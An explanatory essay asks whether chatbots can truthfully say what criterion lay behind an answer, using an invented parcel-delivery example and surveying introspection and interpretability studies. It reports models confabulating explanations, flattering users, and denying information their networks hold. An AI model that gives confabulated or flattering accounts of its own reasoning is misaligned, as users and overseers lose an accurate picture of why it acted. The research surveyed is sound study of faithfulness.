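# Can a chatbot say what it meant by a word like "efficient"?

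## The question and a worked example

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Their answers contain many words, such as "efficient", "safe" or "fair", that people apply by more than one standard. A user who wants to know which standard an answer relied on will usually ask a follow-up question, which is a later question in the same conversation about an answer the model has already given. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave the answer. Researchers and philosophers disagree about the value of such accounts, and a small example makes the disagreement easier to follow.

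The case is invented. A shopkeeper asks a chatbot which of three ways to deliver a parcel is the most efficient, and supplies these figures:

| Delivery | Cost per parcel | Energy per parcel | Time per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 2.00 euros | 0.9 kWh | 30 minutes |
| Cargo bike | 2.60 euros | 0.1 kWh | 40 minutes |
| Courier | 5.00 euros | 0.6 kWh | 12 minutes |

The chatbot answers "the van". The shopkeeper asks what it meant by "efficient", and it replies "the most output for the least waste".

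The output is a delivered parcel, but that reply doesn't specify what counts as waste, and the best option depends on it. If the waste is money, the van is best, with 0.5 parcels per euro against 0.38 for the bike and 0.2 for the courier. If it is energy, the bike is best, with ten parcels per kilowatt-hour against 1.7 for the courier and 1.1 for the van. If it is time, the courier is best, with five parcels an hour against two for the van and 1.5 for the bike. The chatbot could have given the same reply word for word if it had picked the bike or the courier, so the shopkeeper knows no more about its criterion than before.

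The answer itself is a better clue, though it fits more than one meaning of "efficient". Only the cost column puts the van first, which suggests that "efficient" meant cheap, but the van also wins under many mixtures of the three columns. If the shopkeeper's time is added to the price, the van stays ahead as long as an hour is worth less than 10 euros; above that, the courier overtakes it. If a charge for energy is added instead, the van stays ahead of the bike up to 0.75 euros per kilowatt-hour. Changing the prices and asking again would narrow the range of mixtures that fit. The figures may also have had little to do with the answer, since the van heads the list and vans and parcels often appear together in writing.

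### Three questions in one

"What did you mean?" runs together three things that the shopkeeper might want to know:

1. Did the answer "the van" depend on a definite criterion?
2. If so, can the model still reach that criterion when the follow-up question arrives?
3. If it can, does the reply report it?

Suppose the chatbot based its answer only on cost. By the time the shopkeeper asks what it meant, it might have no trace of that criterion left, and "lowest cost per parcel" would be a correct guess. Or a trace might remain, but the chatbot might give a stock phrase without using it. If the chatbot answered "van" only because the van was first in the list, it had no criterion to report, and any definition it offers would be a false account of how it chose.

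The implicit definition of "efficient" is the criterion, or mix of criteria, that the model's answer actually depended on when it applied the word. The stated definition is what the model, when asked, says the word meant. In the example, the stated definition is also a dictionary definition, which is meant to fit most uses of a word and so doesn't distinguish between rival criteria. The shopkeeper could have avoided this problem by writing "efficient means lowest cost per parcel" in the first message. That would have been a stipulated definition, which fixes a word's meaning in advance for a single occasion.

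"Efficient" can be both ambiguous and vague. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as "bank" does, while a vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries, as "tall" does. "Efficient" can mean cheap, sparing with energy or quick, and the shopkeeper needs to know which meaning applied. Even when it means cheap, the word is still vague, because no sharp line divides efficient prices from inefficient ones and 2.60 euros might fall on either side. But the shopkeeper asked for the *most* efficient option, so only the ranking matters, and 2.00 euros ranks above 2.60 wherever the line is. The problem in this example is therefore ambiguity. Even if "efficient" has a single meaning with a blank for the resource to be saved, the shopkeeper still needs to know what fills the blank.

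A chatbot can ask before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions, especially if the user's input could change the result. The parcel question fits that description well. But the guide also supplies ready-made instructions that push the model to infer what the user wants and proceed with the task, so a shopkeeper who reaches Astra through another firm's product may still get "the van" without a clarifying question.

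### When a self-explanation counts as a report

Suppose the chatbot had replied "lowest cost per parcel". That reply singles out one criterion and agrees with the figures. It is a plausible explanation, meaning that it sounds right. A faithful explanation matches what produced the answer. This one may not, because it would sound just as good if the order of the list had determined the answer. A confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation put together afterwards without access to the real cause. It can be true by luck, so the shopkeeper can't rule out confabulation just by finding that the reply is correct.

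Introspection, by contrast, is a self-report that is accurate and is caused by the internal state it describes. Li (2024) sets out the conditions for a similar idea in *Introspective Interpretability*. In her example, a model diagnoses acid reflux and a user wants to know what the diagnosis was based on. If the model leans towards whatever diagnosis the user suggests, an accurate self-description has to mention the user's suggestion. Li also requires a causal link, so that retraining the model to ignore such suggestions would change its self-description, and training it to describe itself differently would change how it diagnoses.

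Her remaining condition is privileged access, which means that a model has information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Li frames this as a comparison with a second model that has the same resources and sees all of the first model's inputs and outputs. The first model has privileged access only if it explains itself better than the second model explains it. In the parcel case, "lowest cost per parcel" would not pass even if it were true, because anyone who read the table and saw the answer "the van" would guess cost, for the reason given above.

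Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models' self-reports rest on public text that could equally well support a judgement about some other system. She also considers the fluency of these reports poor evidence, because the models learn from human writing and their developers then tune them to talk like a helpful assistant. Her argument goes further than the parcel case requires. She holds that introspection needs a lasting subject who has the thoughts and knows them as its own, and that current models have none. On her account, even a model whose reports followed from its internal states would only be monitoring itself. That could be enough for the shopkeeper, because a true report with the right cause would identify the criterion whether or not the model has a subject who meant it.

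### How the chatbot produces its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model produces "The" this way, and then "van". This procedure doesn't require a definition of "efficient". The calculation that makes "van" likelier than "bike" may compare the costs, depend on the order of the list or combine several influences, and the printed word is the same in each case. Because the draw is partly random, a second run on the same question might produce "the bike".

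Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, Claude restates the question, tries approaches and checks intermediate results before it responds. If that reasoning contained a line such as "cheapest is the van at 2.00", that line would be the strongest written clue to the implicit definition, but it would not be proof. Li notes that many studies have found chains of thought that do not reliably reflect how the model reached its decision.

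The user cannot read the model's full reasoning. Anthropic passes on at most a summary written by a different model, and developers who build on its newer models get no reasoning text by default. The model may also skip reasoning on a simple request, such as one for a three-row table. Anthropic warns that several of its models might refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply.

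### What passes from one turn to the next

The model does not retain its earlier answer between requests. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so the application, or a service that OpenAI runs for it, has to send the earlier messages again with the follow-up question. The model then receives one text containing the shopkeeper's question and figures, the answer "the van" and, at the end, the new question. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same arrangement. The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next turn.

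In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a joke and then writes "Explain why this is funny". The company remarks that the model has all the context it needs, which is reasonable for a joke, since whatever makes it funny is in the words. The parcel question is harder because the visible text shows what "efficient" can mean but not what led the model to answer in favour of the van.

Zakharova quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event and that the steps need not all run on the same machine. Zakharova takes this as a reason to doubt that any single subject persists through the conversation. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a criterion survives, because the same network performs much the same calculation on the same text wherever it runs. When producing later words, the network can also use cached states, the internal results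 it computed for earlier text, through a mechanism called attention.

Hidden reasoning follows different rules, which AI companies have changed recently. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, from when the company recommended GPT-5.5, described a system that kept the visible messages and discarded the reasoning after each turn. OpenAI reversed that default with GPT-5.6, which can use the reasoning from all available earlier turns, and the GPT-6 family supports the same feature. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default on Opus models from 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, Haiku 5.5 and its Fable and Mythos models. On older Opus and Sonnet models, and on Haiku models up to 4.5, it removes the reasoning when the user sends a new message. Google's Gemini models return encrypted records of their reasoning, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* tells developers to send these back with later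 requests so that the model keeps its full context.

Two conversations that look identical to the shopkeeper can therefore give the chatbot different input. On a newer model, the input for its reply may include the line "cheapest is the van at 2.00", if the model wrote one. The chatbot can then name the criterion correctly by using notes that the shopkeeper never sees. On an older model those notes are gone, and the reply can draw only on the visible conversation and what the network computes from it.

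The software around the model adds complications. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. It builds the prompts, processes the answers and tracks the state of the task. In a long conversation, it may also cut earlier text. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can drop the oldest text first, and it offers developers a service called compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. If the summary records that the chatbot recommended the van but omits the energy and time figures, later replies cannot take those figures into account. In the simplest form of compaction, which Anthropic recommends to developers who shorten conversations themselves, only the summary and the new message remain, so the earlier reasoning is lost.

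A product may also switch models between the answer and the follow-up question, for instance when a router (a program that assigns each request to a model) sends the new message to a different one. The new model receives the visible text but may not receive the earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, only the model that produced a piece of reasoning, and certain others, can read it. Switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the earlier reasoning, while switching the other way on Anthropic's own service keeps it. After a switch, the question "what did you mean?" goes to a model that never produced the word. That model may guess well from the transcript, as Li's second model might, but it has no earlier state of its own to report.

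There are three competing views of the chatbot's reply, even when the same model answers both times and can see the whole conversation. The first is that the chatbot makes up its explanation when the user asks, using the visible text and what people commonly write about efficiency. The second is that the earlier meaning is still stored in the model's internal results, where the model or an outside investigator can partly read it back. The third is that no single meaning ever lay behind "the van", so the chatbot has nothing definite to recover.

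## The view that the chatbot makes up its explanation

On the first view, a chatbot that explains its own answer is guessing, much as a stranger who read the conversation would. Whatever made "van" the more likely word does not affect the explanation.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the central reason for this view, taken from a 2024 paper by Advait Sarkar. A model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, and that process gives it no information about how it made an earlier prediction. When the shopkeeper asks what "efficient" meant, the model has no separate way to look up its reasons for "the van", and no written record of them unless it put some into its chain of thought.

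Training does little to make up for this. Developers train a model to give answers that people prefer, but the people who rate an explanation usually can't see the calculation inside the network, so a false explanation that sounds right can score as well as a true one. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users or flatter them, which makes an explanation more welcome without making it more accurate.

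Put as an argument, the view runs:

1. The chatbot answers and explains in separate acts of text generation.
2. Training rewards explanations that sound right, whether or not they match what produced the answer.
3. Nothing in the chatbot's design or training requires the act of explaining to consult the causes of the answer.
4. **(Empirical claim)** The act of explaining does not in fact consult those causes.
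5. The explanation is therefore a confabulation, and if it happens to be true, access to the real cause is not the reason.

Premises 1 to 3 describe how developers build and train chatbots. Premise 4 describes what the trained network does, and it doesn't follow from premise 3, because networks learn many things that nobody required of them. For example, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude picks possible rhyme words before it starts a line of rhyming verse, although its training consisted of predicting one word at a time. The researchers had set out to show that it doesn't plan ahead.

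A habit of consulting earlier causes could arise in the same way if it helped the network predict text. Holders of the view doubt that it would help much, because people wrote most of the text the network learned from, and facts about the network's own calculations would rarely have improved a prediction. This is a reasonable guess about training, but it has to account for the cached states that the network keeps from the earlier text. Premise 4 needs evidence from the models themselves.

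### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In one case from the same Anthropic study, researchers could compare a model's explanation with at least part of its calculation. They searched Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how some features influenced others as the model answered a question.

When the model added 36 and 59, it used several paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out exactly that the sum ends in 5. The paths then combined to give 95.

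The researchers also asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school. It requires finishing the ones column before the tens column, whereas Claude made its rough estimate while it calculated the last digit.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch may arise because the model learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance and developed its own strategies. If that's right, the explanation of 36 plus 59 is fluent schoolbook text with no connection to the calculation the network had just done, as premise 4 predicts.

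Work on other models makes it seem still less likely that these networks add by the schoolbook method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. An explanation based on carrying the 1 would fit both findings badly, though neither is about how models explain themselves.

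Anthropic warns that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, and that some of what the method shows may be an artefact of the tools. Claude could have done something closer to carrying in the part the researchers didn't see. The result is also one example from one model, on a task that people explain in an unusually standard way in writing.

The addition example is also hard to apply to the parcels, because Claude's explanation was wrong about the method but right about the inputs, since the answer did depend on 36 and 59. The network's way of comparing 2.00 with 2.60 may be as strange as its way of adding, but the shopkeeper only needs to know whether it compared costs. A chatbot could be unable to describe its internal workings and still be right about which column of the table affected its answer.

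### Verbal judgments and probabilities

A broader test needs a fact about a model that researchers can measure without asking the model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) uses the model's preferences among sentences. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can tell which of two sentences it prefers by comparing their probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested whether the model's verbal judgments draw on these preferences.

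They tested 21 open models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the largest with 405 billion. The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't, as with "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". For each pair they took two measurements:

- **The direct measure** was the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the first sentence, minus the same figure for the second. A positive result means that the model is more likely to produce the first sentence.
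- **The verbal measure** came from asking the model, for instance, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and comparing the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". The team used eight wordings. Where the prompt showed both sentences, they averaged over the two possible orders, so that a preference for whichever sentence came first would cancel out.

If a model consults its own preferences when it judges a sentence, its verbal judgments should agree with its probabilities. Agreement alone would prove little, because any two models that have learned good English will agree about a lot of sentences. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's verbal judgments with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models were nearly identical, such as versions of the same OLMo model that began training from different random numbers. This comparison is close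 to Li's test for privileged access, with the nearly identical model as the second model. If a model introspects, it should predict its own probabilities better than those of the nearly identical model.

The models did well on grammar by both measures, so they had understood the questions. But the two measures often disagreed about particular pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was around 0.25. The team looked for introspection in the 294 pairs on which the models' answers differed enough to be informative. On those pairs, the correlation between verbal judgments and probabilities never rose above 0.25, even within a single model.

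The models also showed no special insight into themselves. A model's verbal judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The match was significantly worse only with unrelated models, and then by just 0.03. After the team accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities slightly less well than that similarity would predict. A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text, using four sets of 1,000 items that ranged from Wikipedia articles to random strings of words. The result was the same, and it didn't change when the analysis was limited to the largest models.

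This is better evidence for premise 4 than the addition case, because it covers many models and includes the right comparison. The verbal judgments did carry information about language, but a similar model would have supplied it equally well.

Song and colleagues' finding is still a null result, and they accept that larger, closed models might do better. All the models they tested are older than those behind today's leading chatbots. The models also had to judge sentences they were given, whereas the shopkeeper asks about the reasons for an answer the chatbot has already given in the same conversation. A model might fail at the first task and manage the second, though the study gives no reason to expect this.

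Earlier work had suggested otherwise. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, found that models specially trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues reply that this experiment didn't control for how similar the models were, and that ordinary chatbots have had no such training. In some tests, the models in *Looking Inward* also had no advantage, including in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their own answers. That failure matters more to the shopkeeper than the successes, because an explanation of "the van" is only useful if it identifies what swayed the answer.

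### The human parallel

People also give confident explanations that leave out the real cause. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a test they ran in a shop, disguised as a consumer survey. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then asked each person the reason for their choice.

The four pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but they suggested that shoppers may habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see.

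The van is listed first in the parcel table, so the chatbot may likewise have chosen it for its position. If so, it would probably still mention cost when explaining its choice, just as a shopper is more likely to mention the knit or weave of the stockings than where they were on the table.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by applying a theory about what usually causes that sort of choice, rather than by remembering how they made it. Often they share this theory with everyone around them. The best evidence is that, in several of the experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation made predictions that closely resembled the participants' own mistaken reports. If an outsider can produce the same explanation, the participant didn't need any inside information to give it. Song and colleagues' near-twin comparison relies on the same reasoning.

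Another of their experiments shows that an explanation can be reasonable and still miss a cause. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such sets of cues, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students gave reasons such as "Tide is the best-known detergent", which may well have been true and may even have contributed. They almost never mentioned the word pairs unprompted, though nearly all could remember them.

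The analogy with a chatbot holds for the most part. In both cases the explanation is fluent and draws on common ideas about what causes what, and the listener can't tell from the wording whether it is right. It breaks down in at least three places:

- **The theory may not fit the machine.** A shopper's theories about choice are theories about people, and the shopper is a person. A chatbot takes its theories from human writing and applies them to a network that may work quite differently. "I carried the 1" would be a fair description of how many people add 36 and 59.
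- **The chatbot has a better record.** It can reread the exchange word for word, and sometimes its earlier reasoning too. Nisbett and Wilson allow people a small advantage of this sort. Someone who says "I liked the people at the party" can at least check that their six worst enemies weren't there.
- **The pressures are different.** Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. A chatbot needn't feel embarrassed to give a similar denial, because training on what people like to hear could produce one anyway.

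Philosophers still dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On that reading, the shoppers failed to notice an outside influence but could still have known their own deliberations perfectly well.

If the objection succeeds, it helps the chatbot only where the model compared the costs. That comparison was part of the process, so the shoppers' mistake tells us little about whether a model could report it. If the order of the list changed the answer, the shopkeeper needs to hear about an outside influence, and a defence of introspection that excludes such influences doesn't help. In any case, Nisbett and Wilson claim less than some of their readers do, since they say their studies don't show that people could *never*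 report these processes accurately.

### True explanations without introspection

A made-up explanation can be true. Nisbett and Wilson hold that people's accounts of their own thinking are sometimes correct because the theory they apply happens to fit the case. A chatbot can be right in the same way. From the table and its answer, "the van", it can infer that "efficient" meant cheap, because the van is the cheapest option. Any reader could infer the same from the text, but the explanation is still true if cost did decide the answer.

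Such a reply is even causally connected to the original criterion, which led to the word "van", which in turn led to the explanation. But the connection runs through text that anyone can see, so it gives the model no privileged access. The original model might have one advantage over other readers, the ability to partly repeat its own calculation. *Looking Inward* calls this possibility self-simulation and notes that it would explain why the models it tested failed to predict properties of their longer responses.

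Nisbett and Wilson also predict that people will explain their responses correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and incorrectly otherwise. In the parcel case, a chatbot that infers its criterion from the transcript will therefore do well if cost decided the answer and badly if the order of the list did. It will also struggle when more than one criterion mattered. A model that gave some weight to time could still have chosen the van, and on rereading the transcript it could easily report cost alone.

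The method therefore works best on simple cases, where the shopkeeper has the least need for it. With three rows and three columns, the shopkeeper can easily see that the van is the cheapest. With fifty delivery firms and twenty columns, a chatbot gives some help by pointing out which column puts its choice first, and the shopkeeper can check this by sorting the table. The reply is then useful as an analysis of the answer, even if it has no special authority on how the model reached it.

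### Useful as an argument

Herrewijnen and colleagues defend self-explanations on similar grounds. They doubt that these accounts come from genuine introspection, and lack of access is only one of their reasons. They also point out that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision. That applies when the request is made together with the question, but the shopkeeper asked after "the van" was already on the screen. They are also concerned that models produce coherent justifications for wrong answers, and they cite research in which people found such justifications persuasive.

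They nevertheless think self-explanations can be highly "actionable", meaning useful for making better-informed decisions and acting on them. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument that a person can assess. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They would also like different models to put forward competing arguments, and chatbots to translate the results of more technical explanation methods into plain language. The paper is an opinion piece and doesn't test any of these proposals.

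The proposal makes good sense for the parcels. The shopkeeper can check "The van is cheapest, at 2.00 euros" against the table, and it is just as good an argument for the van if cost had no influence on the model. A shopkeeper who cares more about energy will see that it doesn't settle the choice, and could ask another model to argue for the bike.

But Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability complements faithfulness rather than replacing it. These two positions are hard to reconcile without asking what the explanation is for. The shopkeeper needs only a sound argument to choose a delivery for one parcel, but needs to know what the chatbot will do when the figures change before letting it handle next month's deliveries. If it has been picking whatever comes first in the list, the true statement that the van is cheapest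 will give the shopkeeper false confidence, and the mistake will show up as soon as someone sends a table with the courier at the top.

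## The view that the earlier meaning is stored and can be read back

On the second view, the chatbot has more information than a stranger who reads the transcript, because the network's earlier calculation is still available when the follow-up question arrives and the reply can draw on it. Because of how transformers are designed, it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a model loses this calculation as soon as it has printed a word.

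### Why the earlier calculation isn't lost

Chatbots generally run on decoder-only transformers, networks in which the calculation for each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. The network is a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. Attention moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's state. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of the matching token's value it adds to the state.

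If $h_t^{\ell}$ is the state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_t^{\ell} = F_{\ell}\left(h_1^{\ell-1},\, h_2^{\ell-1},\, \dots,\, h_t^{\ell-1}\right)$$

The function $F_{\ell}$ depends only on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The list stops at $t$ because no token can look ahead. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Before the first layer, a token's state depends only on which token it is and where it stands in the text.
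2. If every state after one layer depends only on the text up to its own token, the same is true after the next layer, because the formula uses nothing else.
3. This therefore holds at every layer. It also holds for the keys and values, which the network computes from the states.
4. A follow-up question adds tokens at the end, so it can't change the keys and values of any earlier token.

In the parcel conversation, the network used its states for the table, the question and the first word of the answer, "The", to calculate that "van" was a likely next word. Those states are the same when the shopkeeper asks what "efficient" meant. The company running the model may keep the keys and values in memory, or delete them and run the text through the network again. The same weights applied to the same text give the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences, so the network can attend to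 them in either case as it writes the reply.

The network reproduces the earlier state only if the weights and the text are the same. If the software drops the model's hidden reasoning after each turn, the network processes a shorter text, and any state that depended on the line "cheapest is the van at 2.00" comes out differently. Compaction has the same effect, and switching to another model changes the weights. The printed word is the only record of the random draw that picked "van" over "bike".

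### What later words can't reach

The formula also limits the layers in which later words can use the earlier meaning. Suppose the network has 64 layers and the criterion first forms in layer 60, at the word "The". A later word reads the states that earlier tokens had after layer 60 when it reaches layer 61, so it has only layers 61 to 64 in which to find the criterion and turn it into a phrase such as "lowest cost". If the criterion first forms in layer 64, no later word can read it.

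A longer reply doesn't change this. Information can move up through the layers or across to later tokens, but never down. It can get back to the first layer only if the model writes a token and takes it in as text, which is one reason written reasoning is useful. For example, a model that has written "cheapest is the van" can use those words from the first layer up.

It therefore matters how early the network settled on the van. If it compared the costs in its middle layers, many layers remain that can read the result when the network processes later words. The network can also repeat the comparison from the table instead of reading back the original, but the new comparison could differ from the original.

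### A word that Claude didn't choose

The network's design shows only that a reply could use the earlier states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether trained models do use them by asking Claude models about a word they had apparently just said.

In each trial, Claude read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and had to name the word that came to mind. Before Claude could answer, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as though Claude had written it, a technique called prefilling. He then asked whether Claude had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. Claude typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

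A model could get this right without any stored states, by rereading the exchange and finding that bread has little to do with paintings. Lindsey therefore changed the states and left the text alone. He recorded the model's internal activity when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other topics, which left a numerical pattern for the concept. He added this pattern to the states over the sentence, before the inserted word. This made Claude more likely to accept "bread" as its own choice. In one example it also made up a reason for having thought of bread, then backed away from it as bizarre.

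Lindsey tried this on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often only when he injected the concept within a certain band of layers, and the drop was largest slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting the concept later, over the question about the accident, had no similar effect. He also injected unrelated concepts to check that the disturbance alone didn't cause the change. Of the nine Claude models he tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

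This result is evidence against premise 4 of the argument for confabulation, at least as a general rule. The reply changed when only the earlier states had changed, so the model must have used them. The result also concerns an answer already in the conversation, so it is closer to the shopkeeper's question than the grammar judgments that Song and colleagues studied.

It is less clear how much the model read back. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between recalculating from the raw text and checking a stored intention. Adding "bread" to the states over the sentence may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that the word passed as a natural association. He suggests that the model might need only a fairly simple circuit that checks whether a word fits what the network had predicted. Such a circuit could support "yes, I meant van" without supplying a reason for choosing the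 word. In the "bread" case, the earlier states affected Claude's claim to have meant the word, but its explanation of why was a confabulation.

Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and says that failures of introspection remain the norm. In a separate test, he told the models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. He used only a few prompts, in a situation that models never meet in training or ordinary use, and the patterns he injected may carry meanings besides the intended one. Injecting at the layer that worked best in this test, about two-thirds of the way up, had no effect on whether the model disowned the inserted word. He takes this as a sign of several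 narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

### A concept hidden in the first turn

When Lindsey asked his models about injected thoughts, the injection continued while they answered, so they might have been responding to the ongoing disturbance. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled out that possibility in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed the first user message and a fixed reply, and they stored the resulting keys and values. Then they switched the injection off, added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

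The result depended heavily on whether the first message included a document about introspection. The document explains how information passes between tokens through the cached states, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. These are the average probabilities of "yes":

| First message | Nothing injected | Concept injected |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With the document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

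The 39.9 per cent comes from the current version of the paper; an earlier version gave 39.2. If the document had simply made the model more likely to say "yes", both figures in the bottom row should have risen, but the first hardly changed. Random noise of the same strength as the concept also had almost no effect.

The team then used a "logit lens", which shows which words the model would favour if its calculation stopped at a given layer. Signs of detection appeared from about layer 48. Around layers 58 to 62, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent after an injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore deny having information that its network contains. The later training that teaches a chatbot how to behave may contribute to this by discouraging claims about inner states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Macar and colleagues,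 who raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent by suppressing the internal patterns linked to refusals, although false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

The experiment confirms that information in the cached states can affect a later answer about those states. But the researchers put the concept into layers 21 to 42, which left at least 22 layers above it, so the result provides little evidence about a criterion that first forms near the top.

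Other results make the effect of the document hard to interpret. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text worked better than the explanation of introspection, giving 84 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. On Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers to some questions unrelated to introspection. Its answers to plain factual questions barely changed, but on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" changed by as much as 25.8 percentage points.

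### Noticing something without knowing what

The shopkeeper needs the model to name the criterion, which takes more than detecting that something is in its states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this too, by giving the model a numbered list of nine concepts and reading its choice from the internal layers. They measured how much the choice revealed about the injected concept, from 0 bits for nothing to 3.17 bits for perfect identification. The score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

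Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that noticing an injected concept and naming it depend on different mechanisms. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9 per cent of trials where it answered coherently, and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9 per cent.

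The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. About three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Wrong guesses usually came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names often came much later, as if the injected pattern took time to move the model off its default guess. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the model does detect something unusual but then makes up what it was.

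In another experiment, run only on Qwen, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but the right concept appeared in Qwen's replies much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. For injections in layers 20 to 40, there was no significant difference. In those cases, the cached states seem to have carried enough information for the model to produce the word.

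Lederman and Mahowald think even that falls short of recognition. An injected "bread" pattern makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and this influence can persist in the cached states without the model identifying it as something in its own earlier processing. They make the same point about the Qwen 32B results. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this point and claim only that their model can report that particular concepts were injected.

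This distinction may not matter in practice to the shopkeeper if the chatbot gives the right word for the right reason. The apples raise the more practical worry that a chatbot could use its cached states to judge that it had some criterion, but still name that criterion based on what people usually say about efficiency.

### Oddities in the prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detection shows that a model monitors its internal states. They suspect that models detect anything unusual, whatever its source. To test this, they added a condition in which they changed only the text, with instructions such as "You are obsessed with X".

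When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B behaved roughly as Claude had in Lindsey's study. But they also labelled the odd instructions as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "changed text" as a third choice, Llama performed close to chance, and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely reported anything and couldn't tell the two interventions apart either.

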